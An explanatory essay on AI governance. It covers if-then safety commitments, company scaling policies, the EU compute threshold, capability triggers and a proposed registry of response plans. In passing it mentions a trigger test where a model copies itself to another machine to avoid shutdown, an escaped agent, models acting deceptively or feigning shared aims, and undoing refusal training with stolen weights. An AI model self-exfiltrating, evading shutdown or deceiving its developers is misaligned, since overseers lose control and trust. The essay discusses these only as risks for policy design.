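AI companies have used a version of adaptive planning that relies on testing each model. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) defines an *if-then commitment* as a promise to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer delays the model's release or further development. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023.

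In Karnofsky's main example, the trigger is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer must then make sure that users who try hard to get such advice reliably fail, and that terrorists are highly unlikely to steal the model's weights. Theft matters because anyone with the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot provide both safeguards should not release the model or even store it.

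The hardest part is the test, because nobody can safely run the ideal experiment, which would ask people without expertise to build a weapon, give half of them the model, and see who succeeded. The closest substitute is a set of similar but harmless laboratory tasks. Hong and colleagues ran a trial of this kind with 153 novices and found that help from AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). The trial covered models from mid-2025, and developers had released stronger ones by the time the results came out in February 2026.

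Most developers therefore use quicker tests, such as biology questions. A model that does badly is unlikely to give a weapon maker useful advice, but a good score does not prove that it could. Testers also have to try hard to get the model's best performance, because a different prompt or extra tools might reveal abilities that a casual test missed. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer by making the safeguards compulsory when tests show the capability is close.

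Karnofsky considers such commitments an appealing compromise. People who expect the capability soon can expect the safeguards soon, and those who think it will never arrive can expect to pay for little more than testing. For an escaped agent, the trigger could be a test in which a model copies itself to another machine and avoids shutdown. Such a result was one of the few that the 2023 adversarial collaboration found likely to worry the sceptics. The safeguard could be a rule that no agent may have unsupervised access to its own weights.

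### What happened to the companies' promises

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks along these lines in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI graded each model's risks as low, medium, high or critical. It promised not to release a model rated high or critical after safeguards, and to stop developing one that was still critical. Anthropic tied stricter security and protection against misuse to a series of capability levels, and promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Google DeepMind named dangerous capabilities but left itself free to choose safeguards case by case.

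On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the new version the policy's most significant update yet. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the earlier version, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures could not keep up. The company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

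Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaces the pause with recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and published risk reports with provisions for outside review. An appendix covers commitments that relate to competitors. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps the same main parts.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that Anthropic has basically given up hard commitments and will now rely on arguments that Anthropic itself finds reasonable. He still prefers an open change to a promise broken quietly just before a release. Others dispute what the company had promised. In a LessWrong forum discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalls that Anthropic employees never described the commitment as depending on other companies. The participant argues that if it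 did, Anthropic could have stated that directly in the policy.

A company that pauses alone loses customers and staff to rivals that keep going, and the public gains little safety if a rival builds the dangerous model anyway. OpenAI's revised framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Companies have kept other parts of their frameworks. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) treats that model as having reached the company's threshold for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the next month, because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). That decision presumably cost OpenAI money, so the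 standards had some force. But OpenAI wrote the standards, ran the tests and judged the results, and it could have released the model without breaking any law.

### A threshold in law

A law can apply the same trigger to every company, so that no company has to act alone. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer then has to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. A developer can argue that its model is not dangerous despite its size, but has to prove it.

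Legislators chose computing power because developers can estimate it before training ends and it is hard to dispute. But a fixed threshold becomes less useful over time. Computing gets cheaper, so more ordinary models cross the threshold, and training methods improve, so developers can build equally capable models that stay below it. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If the trend continues, that requirement will fall by a factor of 64 in four years, so a capability that took 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would take about 1.6 × 10²³ in 2028. The threshold also doesn't count the computing a model uses to work on a problem after training, which can make the same model much more capable.

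The Act allows for some of this. Unless the European Parliament or the member states object, the Commission can change the threshold without a new law. It can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk. The 10²⁵ figure therefore works best as an easy first check for deciding which models officials examine, and would be a poor reason to ban one.

### Have RAND's triggers been met?

Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for governments: AI independently completing software projects that would take several weeks, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. If either happened, they write, governments would have to revise plans that assume AGI is a long way off.

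METR's time horizons come closest to measuring the first. Two working weeks are 80 hours, and the best model in February 2026 had a time horizon of about 12 hours (margin of error 5 to 66). If horizons doubled every seven months from then on, models would pass 80 hours in autumn 2027. Starting from 66 hours instead gives April 2026, and starting from 5 gives June 2028. Horizons have grown faster since 2025, which brings the later dates forward but doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the starting point.

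People could also disagree about what counts as completing a project. METR's figure is based on a model succeeding only half the time, and someone who wanted to delay a response could insist on 80%, or on real work instead of tasks that a computer can check. The trigger would be definite only if a government wrote down the success rate, the kind of project and the organisation that runs the test.

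The share of research that AI has automated is even harder to measure, because companies know how fast they are progressing but may not know how much of the work AI does. A simple formula links the two. If research consists of tasks done one after another, and AI does a share *s* of them *k* times as fast as people, then:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

In October, METR estimated that Anthropic's rate of progress had doubled and that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which implies that AI alone sped up progress by a factor of about 1.8. If AI does its tasks instantly, *s* is 44%. If it does them five times as fast as people, *s* is 56%. Anthropic could therefore be on either side of RAND's trigger, depending on how fast AI does its tasks, which outsiders do not know. Even if AI works instantly, METR's full range for the rate of progress, from 1.3 to 3 times, gives values of *s*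 from 19% to 62%. These figures assume that research happens strictly one task at a time, which it does not, so they only show how imprecise the measurement is.

### Milestones that passed without a response

Sarma and colleagues warn against treating such indicators as tripwires that automatically set off a response. AI has already passed professional exams and earned top scores on tests meant to stay hard for years, and no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. They think people will dispute what a milestone means when it arrives, and that the right response will depend on circumstances nobody can foresee. They would instead use indicators to keep an assessment up to date.

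Their own list of indicators shows how quickly an assessment can age. They describe leading models as well below expert level on ARC-AGI-2, although the same publication gives February 2026 scores of roughly 85% for a Google model and 70% for an Anthropic one. They also write that people still direct research strategy and think of new hypotheses. By October, according to Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 was choosing experiments on eight AI research tasks 2.3 times as efficiently, in terms of computing power, as the best of the human experts. Their description of models as having limited ability to carry out complex operations alone in areas such as cybersecurity predates the break-ins of summer 2026.

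The ARC-AGI-2 benchmark was meant to help show whether current methods can produce real reasoning. Its top score is now close to the maximum, but the question remains unsettled because a high score might still reflect methods tuned to that kind of puzzle. An indicator is more useful if people who disagree say beforehand what result would change their minds.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* draws a more drastic conclusion from the missed milestones. It lists triggers that people might have written in 2020, such as AI behaving deceptively or pretending to share its developers' aims, and argues that models have now done all these things or come close, so companies should pause. But triggers are easy to pick after they have been met, and nobody in 2020 had agreed to these. The milestones that Sarma and colleagues list are also weak evidence against triggers, since no government had promised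 to do anything when AI passed a bar exam. Anthropic's dropped promise is better evidence, because the company had agreed on the response beforehand.

Governments can set later triggers for some responses than for others. Help for workers can wait until jobs and wages change, but Sarma and colleagues point out that governments have to prepare unemployment insurance and retraining in advance, because these take years to legislate and set up.

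### A registry of planned responses

If an agent escaped today, a cloud provider would not know whether the developer expected it to disconnect customers. A regulator might learn only during the emergency that the provider and the developer were each waiting for the other to act. Players in RAND's exercises asked for response plans for similar reasons. Mengesha's proposed registry would let these organisations compare their plans before an emergency.

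In this Scenario Response Registry, an independent panel with changing membership would write the scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. The scenarios could be public, with access to the detailed plans limited to the organisations that needed them.

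To discourage empty promises, the authority could reward good plans with lighter regulation, government contracts or access to public computing. A company might also post a bond that it would lose if its trigger was met and it failed to act. Mengesha acknowledges that companies could still file plans they cannot carry out or lobby to keep awkward scenarios off the list, and that officials might mistake a full registry for real preparation. He would start within one country or between two allies and test the plans with regular exercises.

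The case for sharing plans rests partly on the climate experiments in which cooperation collapsed when players did not know how much money was enough. To see why, suppose nine players have given £10 each and the group needs £100. The tenth player's £10 is certain to prevent the catastrophe, so it is worth giving if the catastrophe would cost that player £50. If the amount needed could be anything from £50 to £150, the same £10 lowers the chance of catastrophe by only ten percentage points, which is worth £5 to that player. Every player can reason this way, and expecting the others to hold back gives each player another reason to do so.

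A registry could reduce uncertainty about what everyone else will do, but not about the point at which AI becomes dangerous, which nobody knows. An agreed trigger gives companies a definite point at which to act together, even if the true danger point is somewhat higher or lower. But unlike the players, a real company that keeps going while the others pause may gain a lead worth billions.

### Setting a trigger and keeping to it

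A trigger can give a false alarm or miss a real danger. How sensitive it should be depends on the cost of each mistake. If *F* is the cost of acting when a model is safe, and *M* is the loss that acting would prevent when a model is dangerous, then acting is worthwhile when the chance of danger is above:

*F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a needless delay costs $5 billion and a justified one prevents a net loss of $95 billion, a developer should delay whenever the chance of danger exceeds 5%.

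Most of a sensible trigger's alarms can therefore be false. Suppose one model in 20 is dangerous, and a test catches 90% of dangerous models but also flags 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the test would flag 45 dangerous ones and 95 safe ones, and miss five dangerous ones. About two-thirds of the alarms would be false, but a flagged model would still have a 32% chance of being dangerous, well above the 5% needed to justify a delay. Mengesha points out that false alarms damage a system's credibility and create pressure to relax it. After six or seven needless delays, few ministers would want to defend the trigger. A government could reduce the problem by starting with a smaller response, such as a second test by a different team, and saving the long delay for models that fail both.

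Disputes over whether a trigger has been met are harder to avoid, because the organisation with the best information is often the one that would have to stop. The EU's approach helps because a simple measurement creates a presumption of danger, and the company has to produce the evidence against it. If officials had to prove the danger first, a company could delay them by withholding the evidence they needed.

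The response also has to remain in place until the trigger is met. Anthropic could drop its pause by publishing a new policy. A government would make its response harder to abandon by writing it into law and setting aside the money, because a later government would have to vote to cancel it. Even that offers limited protection. In July 2026, the EU postponed its rules on high-risk AI days before they were due to apply.
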